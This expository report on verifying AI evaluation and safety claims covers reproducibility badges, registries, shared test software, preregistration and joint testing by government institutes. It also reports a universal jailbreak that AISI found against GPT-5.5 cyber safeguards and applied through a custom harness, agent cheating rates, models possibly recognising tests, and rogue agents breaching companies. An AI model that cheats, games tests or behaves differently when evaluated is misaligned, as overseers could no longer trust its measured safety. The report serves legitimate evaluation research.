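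Only the Results Validated badges certify a paper's numbers, and some committees don't award them. In 2024 POPL, a conference on programming languages, offered only the Available, Functional and Reusable badges. ETAPS advises its committees to be careful with the Reproduced badge, because a proper follow-up study may take longer than the review allows. Ordinary committees can't award the Replicated badge, because they work from the authors' materials. Computing time is another obstacle in machine learning. cTuning notes that retraining a model can take weeks or months.

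Older badges can mislead because ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). A Results Replicated badge from 2019 therefore means that another team reused the authors' materials.

None of the badges records a failure. If a committee tries to reproduce a paper's results and can't, the paper gets no badge, and readers can't distinguish it from a paper whose authors never applied.

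Keita and Homan (2026) point out in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that authors could submit working code but report figures from a different, more favourable run. They want an independent service to observe each run and sign a record that authors could not later alter, covering the code, settings, hardware activity and results. The service would also log failed and interrupted runs, so it would expose a developer who tested a model 20 times and published only the best score, unless the other 19 runs took place outside the system.

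### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, took a lighter approach in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes its three parts. Authors had to complete a checklist, stating, for example, whether they had defined their error bars and described how they ran their experiments. The conference expected code with accepted papers but did not require it. It also invited volunteers, many of them on university courses, to try to reproduce accepted papers.

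About 75% of accepted papers at NeurIPS 2019 came with code, up from under 50% the year before. Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, and 34% of reviewers found the answers to the reproducibility checklist useful. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the reproducibility programme had made the papers better.

A checklist also relies on authors to answer accurately. Authors reported including code with about 40% of NeurIPS submissions, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those submissions. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, studied 10,405 responses to a similar checklist at conferences on language technology. They found signs that authors were reporting more detail than before. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but papers with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than that trend would predict.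 Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of those authors ticked every box regardless of what was in the paper.

Pineau and colleagues also cite an attempt to replicate 255 machine learning papers that succeeded for 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not respond. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, so the help may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that an outside replicator's failure to match a safety result is weak evidence that the original was wrong if the developer gave no help.

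### Measured effects in computer security

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues measured the effect of review committees more directly in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*. They collected 744 machine learning papers that four leading computer security conferences published between 2013 and 2022. They looked for each paper's code and tried to run it, allowing up to an hour for setup and debugging. About 60% of the papers had no code, and 56% of the available artifacts did not run.

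The share of papers with code did not differ significantly before and after 2020, when the first of the four conferences set up an artifact review committee, but reviewed artifacts worked more often than others. This was a weak test of the committees because the other three conferences had none during the period and authors could choose whether to take part.

A 2025 follow-up, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues), compared two smaller conferences that had artifact review committees with two that did not. Of 2,009 papers, about 10% came with code that ran, and 3.9% had results that the team could reproduce, usually to within 10% of the published figures. At ACSAC, which had a committee, over 90% of the artifacts went through review, and those artifacts were more likely to run. At WiSec, which also had a committee, artifacts were about as good as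 at the conferences without one. These figures don't show whether review improves code or whether authors with good code are more likely to submit it for review.

Materials also disappear. The team found 56 broken links to code, more than half of them in papers from the previous four years. The Available badge may help, since *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) cites evidence linking the badge to long-term availability.

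### A proposal for frontier safety claims

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed that NeurIPS set a stricter standard for papers that make safety claims about highly capable models. The standard would apply if training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that EU law also uses. It would also apply to models of any size if the paper reported any test for weapons assistance, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception.

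Authors would have to submit a claim inventory listing, for each safety claim, the materials needed to check it, how openly they will share those materials, and what remains uncertain. A scope statement would specify which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, which parts of the surrounding software were present, and why the results might differ in practice. Outsiders lacked much of this information when they tried to explain o3's two FrontierMath scores.

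Each claim would then go into a public, controlled or restricted disclosure tier. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the tiers with a hypothetical developer that claims its model does not exceed a "medium uplift" threshold, meaning a set level of help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its evidence is a set of 2,400 test prompts.

By default, the developer would publish the prompts, code, grading rules, model version and instructions for rerunning the test, and the claim would carry full weight. But a set of 2,400 probing questions about weapons could help an attacker, so the developer asks for controlled disclosure.

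A confidential panel then receives the full prompts, the grading instructions, the reasons for the threshold, the score for each prompt and access to the exact model version. The public gets a summary of the methods and results, the reasons for secrecy, and a statement from the panel of 200 to 500 words. In the example, the panel finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope but adds three caveats:

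- The model that graded the responses disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample.
- The test did not include agent software, so the claim doesn't cover use of the model as an agent.
- Nobody checked whether the model's behaviour changed because it recognised the test.

If the 8% rate held for the whole set, about 190 grades would be in dispute. The developer had not allowed for this error in its threshold calculation, so a reader would still want to know how close the model came to the threshold.

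If the developer refuses to show the prompts even to the panel, the claim becomes restricted. The developer may still mention the test but must explain the secrecy, and it can't use the result to argue that the model is below the threshold or ready for release. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling", which means shrinking the claim to what the available evidence can support. A paper whose main finding rests on restricted evidence would not be suitable for NeurIPS as an empirical safety paper. Reviewers would check the authors' choice of tier, and the panel could move a claim to the public tier if its materials were not really sensitive.

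Under the plan, ordinary reviewers would check the inventories and scope statements in the first year. In the second year, NeurIPS would pilot a panel of five to seven people serving three-year terms, which would take at most five papers per cycle. In the third year, accepted papers would carry labels such as "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim". Government institutes and other organisations with secure facilities would host the sensitive materials.

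Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each paper would take the panel 40 to 60 hours, or roughly 6 to 12 hours per member. That is enough time to study the developer's materials closely, but probably not to repeat a large test.

### Objections to tiered disclosure

Some test materials are too dangerous to publish, so a reproducibility requirement could look irresponsible. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that materials can be disclosed under controls without being published. Medical ethics boards already review patient data in confidence, and security teams examine software flaws before announcing them. Similarly, authors in artifact review can already earn the Functional badge by showing their materials only to the committee.

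Some of the most serious safety claims depend on live tests of weapons uplift, which the proposal gives as its example of evidence too sensitive even for a panel. The rule would stop authors from overstating the results of such tests at NeurIPS, but it would not help outsiders learn whether the claims were true.

The companies under review could also influence the panel, because few people are qualified to judge these tests and many of them have ties to developers. The proposal would require members to step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or received funding from the company in the past two. Logs would record who had seen the materials. The membership rules are not fully consistent. The main text admits only unaffiliated academics and staff of government institutes, but an appendix adds researchers from evaluators such as METR, provided that no single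 developer supplies most of the organisation's funding. The panel is also supposed to work without knowing who the authors are, but instructions for accessing a frontier model would probably reveal its developer.

A third objection is that developers could publish somewhere other than NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit important work there because peer review gives it a credibility that corporate reports lack. They also argue that if a company can't meet even the controlled standard, that is useful information about the claim. This is the least convincing of their replies because peer review is slow. In 2019, NeurIPS authors submitted papers in May and final versions in October. A developer that wants to justify releasing a model is unlikely to wait that long.

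### A track for refutations

Some errors will get through any review before publication. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning conferences have no reliable way to correct a paper afterwards. Journals can retract papers or attach corrections, but the largest conferences generally leave this to the authors. Critics often turn to blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks their work and the original authors can wait for the attention to fade. In one case, a researcher found that a new training method had outperformed only a badly tuned rival, but reported this only on Twitter, believing that the field would not value a paper about it.

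Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences such as NeurIPS to create a "refutations and critiques" track. Reviewers would look for rigorous, constructive work that challenges a central part of an influential paper. The criticized paper's authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original.

The name deliberately covers more than failed reproductions, because a result can be reproducible and still mislead. For instance, several prominent papers concluded that AI models would degrade quickly as they trained on the output of earlier models, but in their experiments each new model trained only on output from the latest generation. When other researchers mixed in real data, they found little or no degradation. Rerunning the original code would not have revealed the problem, which was the assumption that no real data would be mixed in.

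Cotra's objection that vague claims can't be cleanly disproved applies to research papers too. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who complained that the designers of a supposedly private system never defined privacy, so no attack could count as breaking it.

Critics of the idea might reply that good refutations already appear in the main conference programme and sometimes win awards. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper being challenged and are occasionally connected to its authors. Refutations can also be wrong. One team reported that a defence against adversarial attacks did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and revised the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore favour strict review and possibly several rounds of exchange with the original authors.

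In 2026, NeurIPS announced an experimental track in its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* for studies that confirm published claims, fail to reproduce them or test how far they generalise. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept each study, and the conference will then present selected ones in Sydney in December. The track is narrower than the one Schaeffer and colleagues propose, because reproducibility must be the central focus. The call contains nothing like the Oxford claim inventory or disclosure tiers.

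### System cards and matching reruns

The NeurIPS track accepts only studies of papers that leading machine learning conferences and journals have published since 2025. A team that failed to reproduce a figure in a system card could not use the track to dispute that figure. Developers don't submit system cards to conferences, so no artifact committee asks for the underlying materials, and the Oxford rules would not apply either.

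An outside team can still submit its own work. In the invented chatbot dispute, the experts who bypassed the safeguards on 22% of requests could write a paper and ask a committee to check their materials. A badge would make their figure more credible, but the developer would not have to reply.

If the developer did submit a paper, another team might match its figure closely enough to earn the Reproduced badge. But the 200 requests might have been too easy, or the grader might have marked dangerous answers as harmless, and the rerun would repeat either fault. Olszewski and colleagues warn that errors in the original code carry over into a reproduction. Pineau and colleagues see value in rebuilding a method from its written description instead of reusing the code. This could expose a programming error in the grader, but it could not show that the requests were too easy.

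## Shared test software, blind test sets and registries of results

Two testers who disagree can compare their work without a conference committee. They can run their tests in the same software, ask a third party to try the model on questions its developer has never seen, or enter both results in a shared database. Testers can also use these methods to check figures from a system card.

### What shared software fixes

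The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, a widely used testing package, as open-source software in May 2024. Testers use it to write tests, run them on different models, score the responses and keep detailed logs. A companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made tests. According to AISI, Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and other government institutions have also adopted the software.

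An Inspect test specifies the items, the steps the model follows and the grading method. A second team that runs the same test on the same model therefore avoids many accidental differences, which can be large. *SafetyRepro* (2026) describes an experiment that tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three popular packages: Inspect, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness. The settings were nominally identical, with 300 examples and the same random seed. Scores still differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and by up to 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias.

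The packages were measuring different things. For TruthfulQA, the LM Evaluation Harness measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each possible answer, while Inspect measured the probability of the letters A, B, C and D. A reader who saw only the scores and the benchmark's name might have suspected one of the testers of carelessness or dishonesty.

Inspect also saves a log of each run. According to AISI's *Eval Logs*, the log includes the task, the model, the settings, and the input, output and target answer for every item. AISI's *Log Viewer* describes a viewer in which a reader can open a single item and see the explanation for its score. AISI's *Analysis* covers other tools, which search the transcripts for refusals, badly configured test environments and signs that the model recognised the test.

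A log is most useful in disputes about grading. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, distinguishes re-scoring from re-generation. Re-scoring applies a different grading rule to saved responses, so any change in the score comes from the rule. Re-generation means running the questions through the model again, which may produce different responses even with identical settings. In the invented chatbot dispute, the university lab could use a log to regrade all 1,000 of the developer's attempts without querying the chatbot again.

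Identical software and settings do not guarantee the same score. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks in which an AI agent must use software tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, although the setup was the same each time. The agent took different paths through the tasks, and the grader, a language model, wrote new criteria for each run.

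Shared software also doesn't determine which test to run. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares benchmarks that all take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies but differ in their prompts, graders and scoring thresholds. The models at the top and bottom of the safety rankings mostly stayed there from one setup to another, but fine-tuned models (those adapted through further training) changed rank considerably. Two teams using Inspect could therefore disagree about which of two fine-tuned models is safer if they picked different benchmarks.

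METR's move to Inspect shows how an evaluator can change software and keep its results comparable. In January 2026 METR switched from a framework called Vivaria to Inspect and added tasks to its time-horizon suite. OpenAI cites this as good practice because METR reported the change and retested models under the new setup. Without the retests, a recent model might have looked better than an older one only because the software had changed. But the tasks changed at the same time, so comparing a model's old and new time horizons would not by itself show how much Inspect had affected the result.

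### Who picks the harness

Two teams that use Inspect can still give the model different harnesses. The argument for a fixed harness is that score differences are then more likely to come from the models. METR uses a small set of harnesses, including ReAct and Triframe, for each batch of time horizons it reports together.

However, a fixed harness can understate what a model can do. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important details of earlier work during a long task. A tester whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

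The developer usually knows best how to get strong performance from its model, so evaluators have good reason to ask it for advice. OpenAI gives outside evaluators this kind of guidance and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent, so that they don't test a model with less support than ordinary users are likely to have.

A developer that wants to show its model falls below a danger threshold has a conflict of interest, though, because a weak harness makes that easier. An outside evaluator may not know what the guidance leaves out. OpenAI also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a possible fixed harness for comparing coding agents. Rivals could fairly object that OpenAI built Codex and may have designed it around its own models.

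No harness is likely to suit every model equally well. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark for AI agents. Running the models in Claude Code cost less than running them in another harness, CORE-Agent, but it made one model substantially more accurate and the other less accurate. Fixing either harness in advance would therefore have put one of the two models at a disadvantage.

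Tests of safeguards raise the same problem. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious queries OpenAI had provided. They then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern throughout a long interaction. A standard harness would have missed this attack. However, OpenAI warns that testers can also exaggerate a risk by assuming that an attacker has an unrealistically large budget.

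For comparisons between models, OpenAI would accept a fixed set of standard harnesses that testers choose in advance. It considers a separate harness for every model and task better in principle but impractical for now. If testers published the score from each harness, readers could compare models using scores from the same harness. They could also judge whether a model is below a danger threshold, but for that they should use its best score from any realistic harness, after allowing for chance, because an attacker can choose the harness too.

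### Test sets that developers never see

A blind test set guards against leaked items. A third party keeps the items secret and runs the models on them itself.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency, launched a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it. Participation is voluntary, and NIST (2026) invites both data providers and model providers. Data providers contribute an original dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on them. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with a measure of uncertainty.

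AITE does not yet test AI safety. The three initial tasks listed in NIST's *FAQs* concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. In all three, models that can process both pictures and text analyse images. NIST had results from only one model at launch. NIST's overview and FAQs do not mention any test of dangerous capabilities, safeguards or misbehaviour, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) called the programme "focused on AI model safety analysis". PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes the video tasks as relating to public safety, which is distinct from AI safety.

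The programme could take on safety tests later. NIST intends to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tests, but gives no dates for the later phases. It also wants the system to be secure enough for sensitive but unclassified government data, which might make it suitable for some test items that are too risky to publish. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets by how easy they are to add and their likely impact.

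A blind test would still settle only part of a safety dispute. Under a voluntary programme, a developer that expects a bad result can decline to submit its model. The questions are also harder to keep secret when a model runs only on the developer's own servers, because the tester has to send them there. If the questions are secret, outsiders can't check whether they are too easy or the answer key is wrong, so they have to trust the tester. NIST warns that results on AITE's few datasets may not carry over to new data, and it does not endorse any product it tests.

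### How a registry records a result

A registry can collect existing results without anyone running a new test. Batzner and colleagues built Every Eval Ever, a common format and public database for evaluation results. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors had taken them from papers, leaderboards and test logs in 31 formats.

Each record describes one run and has up to five parts. The table shows how someone might enter the invented chatbot's 4% attack success rate.

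| Part of the record | What it contains | Entry for the invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test and where the result came from | The developer; system card |
| Model | Which model, and which service or software ran it | Version 1; service unknown |
| Configuration | Settings such as randomness and number of samples | Five attempts per request; other settings unknown |
| Results | The score, what it measures and whether higher is better | 4% of requests; lower is better |
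| Individual items (optional) | Prompts, responses and scores | Not provided |

In the format that Batzner and colleagues describe, the source section includes a label for who ran the test, which can be the model's developer ("first party"), an independent party ("third party") or the contributors of the record ("self"). The label helps readers judge incentives, but it is coarse, and participants report their relationship to the developer themselves. A contracted evaluator that needs the developer's approval to publish might get the same label as an academic who has never spoken to the company.

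Software converts logs from Inspect, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness into a common format. An automatic check then looks for missing fields, wrong data types and possible duplicates. The check can't establish that the score is true, so a developer that measured 8% but reported 4% could still submit a valid record.

The maintainers of Every Eval Ever never change accepted records. If a contributor made a mistake, the maintainers attach a correction or a retraction and leave the original visible. They also keep conflicting results. For example, Meta's LLaMA 65B model has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The scores differ because they came from different evaluation software, and the maintainers keep both as valid.

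A registry is far more useful when it includes results for individual items. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the new scores with the official ones item by item, which revealed two problems that average scores alone would not have shown. On one benchmark, the order of the data had changed, so the two runs had used different examples and could not be compared. On another, the official record contained empty responses from the model Pythia, which had therefore scored zero, but the rerun produced answers, though mostly bad ones.

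Some smaller differences remained unexplained. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that their format can show a discrepancy but not always its cause, especially when nobody recorded how the model was run. 98% of results in the database do not include the name of the service that ran the model, and the choice of service affected every model in Epoch AI's comparison of hosting services.

### What an audit of public results found

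Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a tool in June 2026 that helps readers interpret such records. It combines data from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and gives readers four kinds of information about a result:

- whether basic settings needed to rerun the test are missing
- how complete the benchmark's documentation is
- who reported the result, and what risks are associated with the benchmark
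- whether results from different setups or organisations diverge by more than 5%

Researchers can use the tool to see exactly which settings differ, and policymakers can choose a plain-language summary. The tool does not grade developers or determine which result is right.

Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure. Of these, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one basic field needed to rerun the test. The maximum response length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was missing from 93.9%.

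Even the remaining 3.5% may be hard to reproduce exactly, because the tool's minimum list leaves out the random seed and the hardware. Developers reported less than third parties did. Across the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both had published results, developers had filled in an average of 0.0% of the basic fields and third parties 16.6%.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, so most results had nothing to conflict with. Among the other 1.8%, the tool flagged a divergence between parties in 7.2% of cases. Reuel and colleagues also looked at 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same measure, and found that scores diverged by more than 5% in 94 of them (51.9%). These groups are a tiny part of the data, so this does not mean that half of all published results are in dispute.

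Safety benchmarks relied less than most on results that came only from the developer, which made up 0.8% of their results, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents and 12.5% for general ones. But a safety result from one outside tester still has no second result to check it against. The figures also cover only public results entered in the database, so they are a poor guide to the private tests behind many safety claims in system cards.

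The 5% threshold is the same for every test and ignores sampling error. In one of the tool's sample warnings, scores "diverge by 0.07", which suggests that 5% means five percentage points on a test scored from 0 to 100%. If so, the tool would often flag differences caused by chance. The 23 LiveMCPBench runs had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so the gap between two runs would have a standard deviation of 5.4 × √2, or about 7.6 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, two runs of the same setup will differ by more than five points about half the time. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, none of the eight gaps that Epoch AI found between its own scores and developers' scores reached five points.

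The flag can also miss important differences when rates are low, as attack success rates often are. Suppose a developer measures 1% and an outside team measures 4%, each in 5,000 attempts. The second rate is four times the first, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but the flag could miss it because the gap is only three points. A better flag would account for the number of attempts, as the two-proportion test does.

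In the invented dispute, a registry would count the developer's 4% and the experts' 22% as results from two different benchmarks, because they came from different sets of requests, so it would not flag the conflict. Someone would have to notice that both figures bear on the claim that the chatbot has adequate safeguards.

### Registering tests in advance

A registry of finished tests contains only the results that somebody chose to release. Preregistration addresses this by having testers deposit their plan in a public or confidential archive before they start. For a safety test, the plan could specify the model version, items, harness, number of attempts and grader, as well as the result that would count against the claim. Readers could then check whether the testers had followed it.

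Selective reporting can greatly distort results even if every published run is genuine. If a tester ran LiveMCPBench five times and reported only the best score, that score would on average be about six points above the mean. In a test of safeguards, a developer could report only the run with the fewest successful attacks. If a published plan had specified five runs, readers would easily notice that four were missing.

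AI testers have barely begun to preregister their tests. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and Reuel and colleagues found that it was filled in for 0.0% of the benchmarks in their audit. They preregistered their own literature review and cite PREP-Eval, a draft protocol for registering AI tests.

Medicine has much more experience with registries. The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of medical trials, in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals made advance registration a condition of publication. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later.

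One explanation is that researchers could no longer search their data for the most favourable outcome and present it as the one they had planned to measure. However, this was a before-and-after comparison in a single field. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had also improved, which may have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit.

Registration alone doesn't stop selective reporting. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 323 published trials and found that only 147 had adequate registrations. In 46 of those, the main outcome in the paper differed from the registered one. The team could assess the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result.

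Journals did not reliably correct the problem when told about it. For *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the trials' plans. They found that 58 trials had discrepancies that called for a correction letter, and they sent one for each. The journals published 23 of the letters.

Registration therefore makes selective reporting easier to catch, but someone has to compare the plan with the paper and someone else has to act on any discrepancy. Registration may be even less effective for AI tests. A drug company can't easily run a large trial in secret because it needs patients and doctors, but an AI developer can test its model privately, see the result and then register a plan for a test it knows the model will pass. Compulsory registration would not prevent this unless the rule also covered private runs or required new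 test items.

A rigid plan could also hinder good elicitation. Testers often discover halfway through that a model needs a different tool or a better prompt, and testing without it would understate the danger. To avoid this, they could register the claim, the grading rule and the threshold in advance, and then record each later change to the harness and the reason for it.

### One tester's tracker

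In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker resembles a registry, but Gray Swan writes the benchmarks, runs the models and publishes the results itself. Soon after its launch, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. It gets many of its attacks from public competitions, in which people try to break the safeguards of models whose names they do not know.

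Because one company runs all the tests, its results should be easier to compare than results collected from many sources. For example, the tracker reports how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. If these rates came from the developers' own system cards, readers might not know whether the companies had defined cheating in the same way.

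The tracker also specifies that its figures are for a single attempt. The chance of breaking a model's safeguards against chemical misuse in one attempt is given as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Because these are single-attempt rates, they are useful mainly for comparing the two models. Results from a November competition give some idea of how much attackers vary. About 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model.

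The main weakness of a tracker run by a single tester is the lack of competing results. If Gray Swan's grader mistakes a harmless shortcut for cheating, the error could affect every model in the table. Outsiders can't rerun the private test items. Gray Swan has an independence policy, a public log of changes and a way to report errors, but a developer that disputes its score has to complain to the company that wrote and graded the test.

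Gray Swan allows others to reuse its tracker's data, so a contributor could add the tracker's cheating rates to the Every Eval Ever registry, next to any figures from developers or academics. Readers would then see where the results disagreed and, if the records were detailed enough, which settings differed. But the registry's maintainers decide only whether a record is valid and whether it needs a correction. They cannot make a developer release its logs, rerun a test or withdraw a safety claim.

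## Government AI safety institutes as testers and referees

Government AI institutes run their own tests, sometimes on models that the public can't use yet, whereas registries depend on results that others choose to release. The institutes also have no AI product to sell. They are natural candidates to referee disputes over safety results, but few have any legal power to do so.

### Access and powers

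The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the measurement agency that runs AITE. Both were called "AI safety institutes" until 2025. Several other governments, including those of Singapore, Japan, Canada and South Korea, have set up similar bodies.

Developers usually give the institutes access by agreement. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that AISI got early access to Claude Mythos Preview this way. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking ability of advanced American models, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this framework is also voluntary. An institute needs no permission to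 test a model whose weights anyone can download. If the developer of a closed model refuses access, the institute has to use the public version, as outside researchers do.

Neither AISI nor CAISI can demand access to a model, block its release or make a developer change a figure in its system card. They can warn the developer privately, brief their governments and publish their findings. The European AI Office is an exception because EU law gives it powers over developers.

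### Three institutes test the same model

AISI, CAISI and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members changed the name and mandate after a meeting in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the members agree that evaluators should report their methods in enough detail for others to replicate the results.

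The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already tried this on themselves in October and November 2024, when each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the scores.

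| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, so they did not expect the gap of more than six points. They exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. The teams had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer from a response differently. After the teams corrected for both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

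A small gap of 1.6 points remained between the British and American scores. The network gives margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points for them, which match one standard error on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. The gap therefore has a z-score of about 2, which makes chance a borderline explanation. The choice of worked examples may also have contributed, since the American and Singaporean teams used the same ones and scored within 0.2 points of each other.

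The SQuAD2.0 scores differed because the teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The American team asked it to reason and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The other two gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. None of these choices was a mistake, so the institutes kept all three scores and discussed what each approach was good for.

This is the clearest case so far of official testers settling a disagreement over a number, and they needed weekly meetings and complete access to one another's logs to do it. None of the three had a commercial reason to hide anything, though a developer in the same position might.

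### Joint tests of AI agents

In February 2025 the network tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A larger exercise on AI agents followed. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the exercise aimed more to study testing methods than to rate models, and the institutes mostly divided the work instead of producing rival scores.

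Half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages on two models, and institutes with fluent speakers graded the transcripts. Depending on the language, one model behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks and the other in about 14% to 35%.

Two further models graded the same transcripts and disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. In some cases an agent had started on a malicious request and then paused to ask for clarification. The human graders failed it because it had partly complied, but some of the grading models passed it because it had not finished. The grading models were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans, so no single correction would fix the scores in every language. People also disagreed with one another, for example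 over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

The other half covered hacking. The British and Australian institutes and the European AI Office tested two open models on two sets of hacking tasks, then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no extra successes, although one model had run out of tokens on about 81% of the harder tasks it failed. AISI later tested stronger models and found large gains from higher limits, so a token limit that is fair for one generation of models may be too low for the next.

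Seah and colleagues also report that raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, hurt Model E but made little difference to Model F. AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account of the same work, reverses the two models. Seah and colleagues reach their version in two separate analyses, so the error is probably in the shorter account. The institutes withheld the models' names, so outsiders can't settle the matter by rerunning the test, and nobody can use the results to check a developer's claim about a particular model.

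### The July 2026 guidance

In July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul, the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, who don't have to follow it. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the guidance as a way to make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

Its scope is narrow. It covers existing tests that software can grade, most of them tests of capability. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), lists what it leaves out:

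- attacks on safeguards (red-team testing)
- behavioural tendencies
- AI agents
- assessments by subject experts
- studies of how much a model helps people do a task
- open-world evaluations
- building new tests
- interpreting results

An evaluator can therefore use the guidance to produce a sound capability score, but not to decide whether the score supports a claim that the model is below a danger threshold. The guidance would not help either side in the invented chatbot dispute, because both the 4% and the 22% come from attacks on safeguards.

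The advice on records would help a referee most. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* tells evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and any grading model, and to record the model version, the hosting service, the exact code version and the settings. Evaluators should label each log so that others can tell a trial run from the final one. They should also divide the test items into three groups: a few (two to five, for example) for exploration, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the rest for the final score. Otherwise, an evaluator could adjust the prompts to suit the same questions that produce the reported score.

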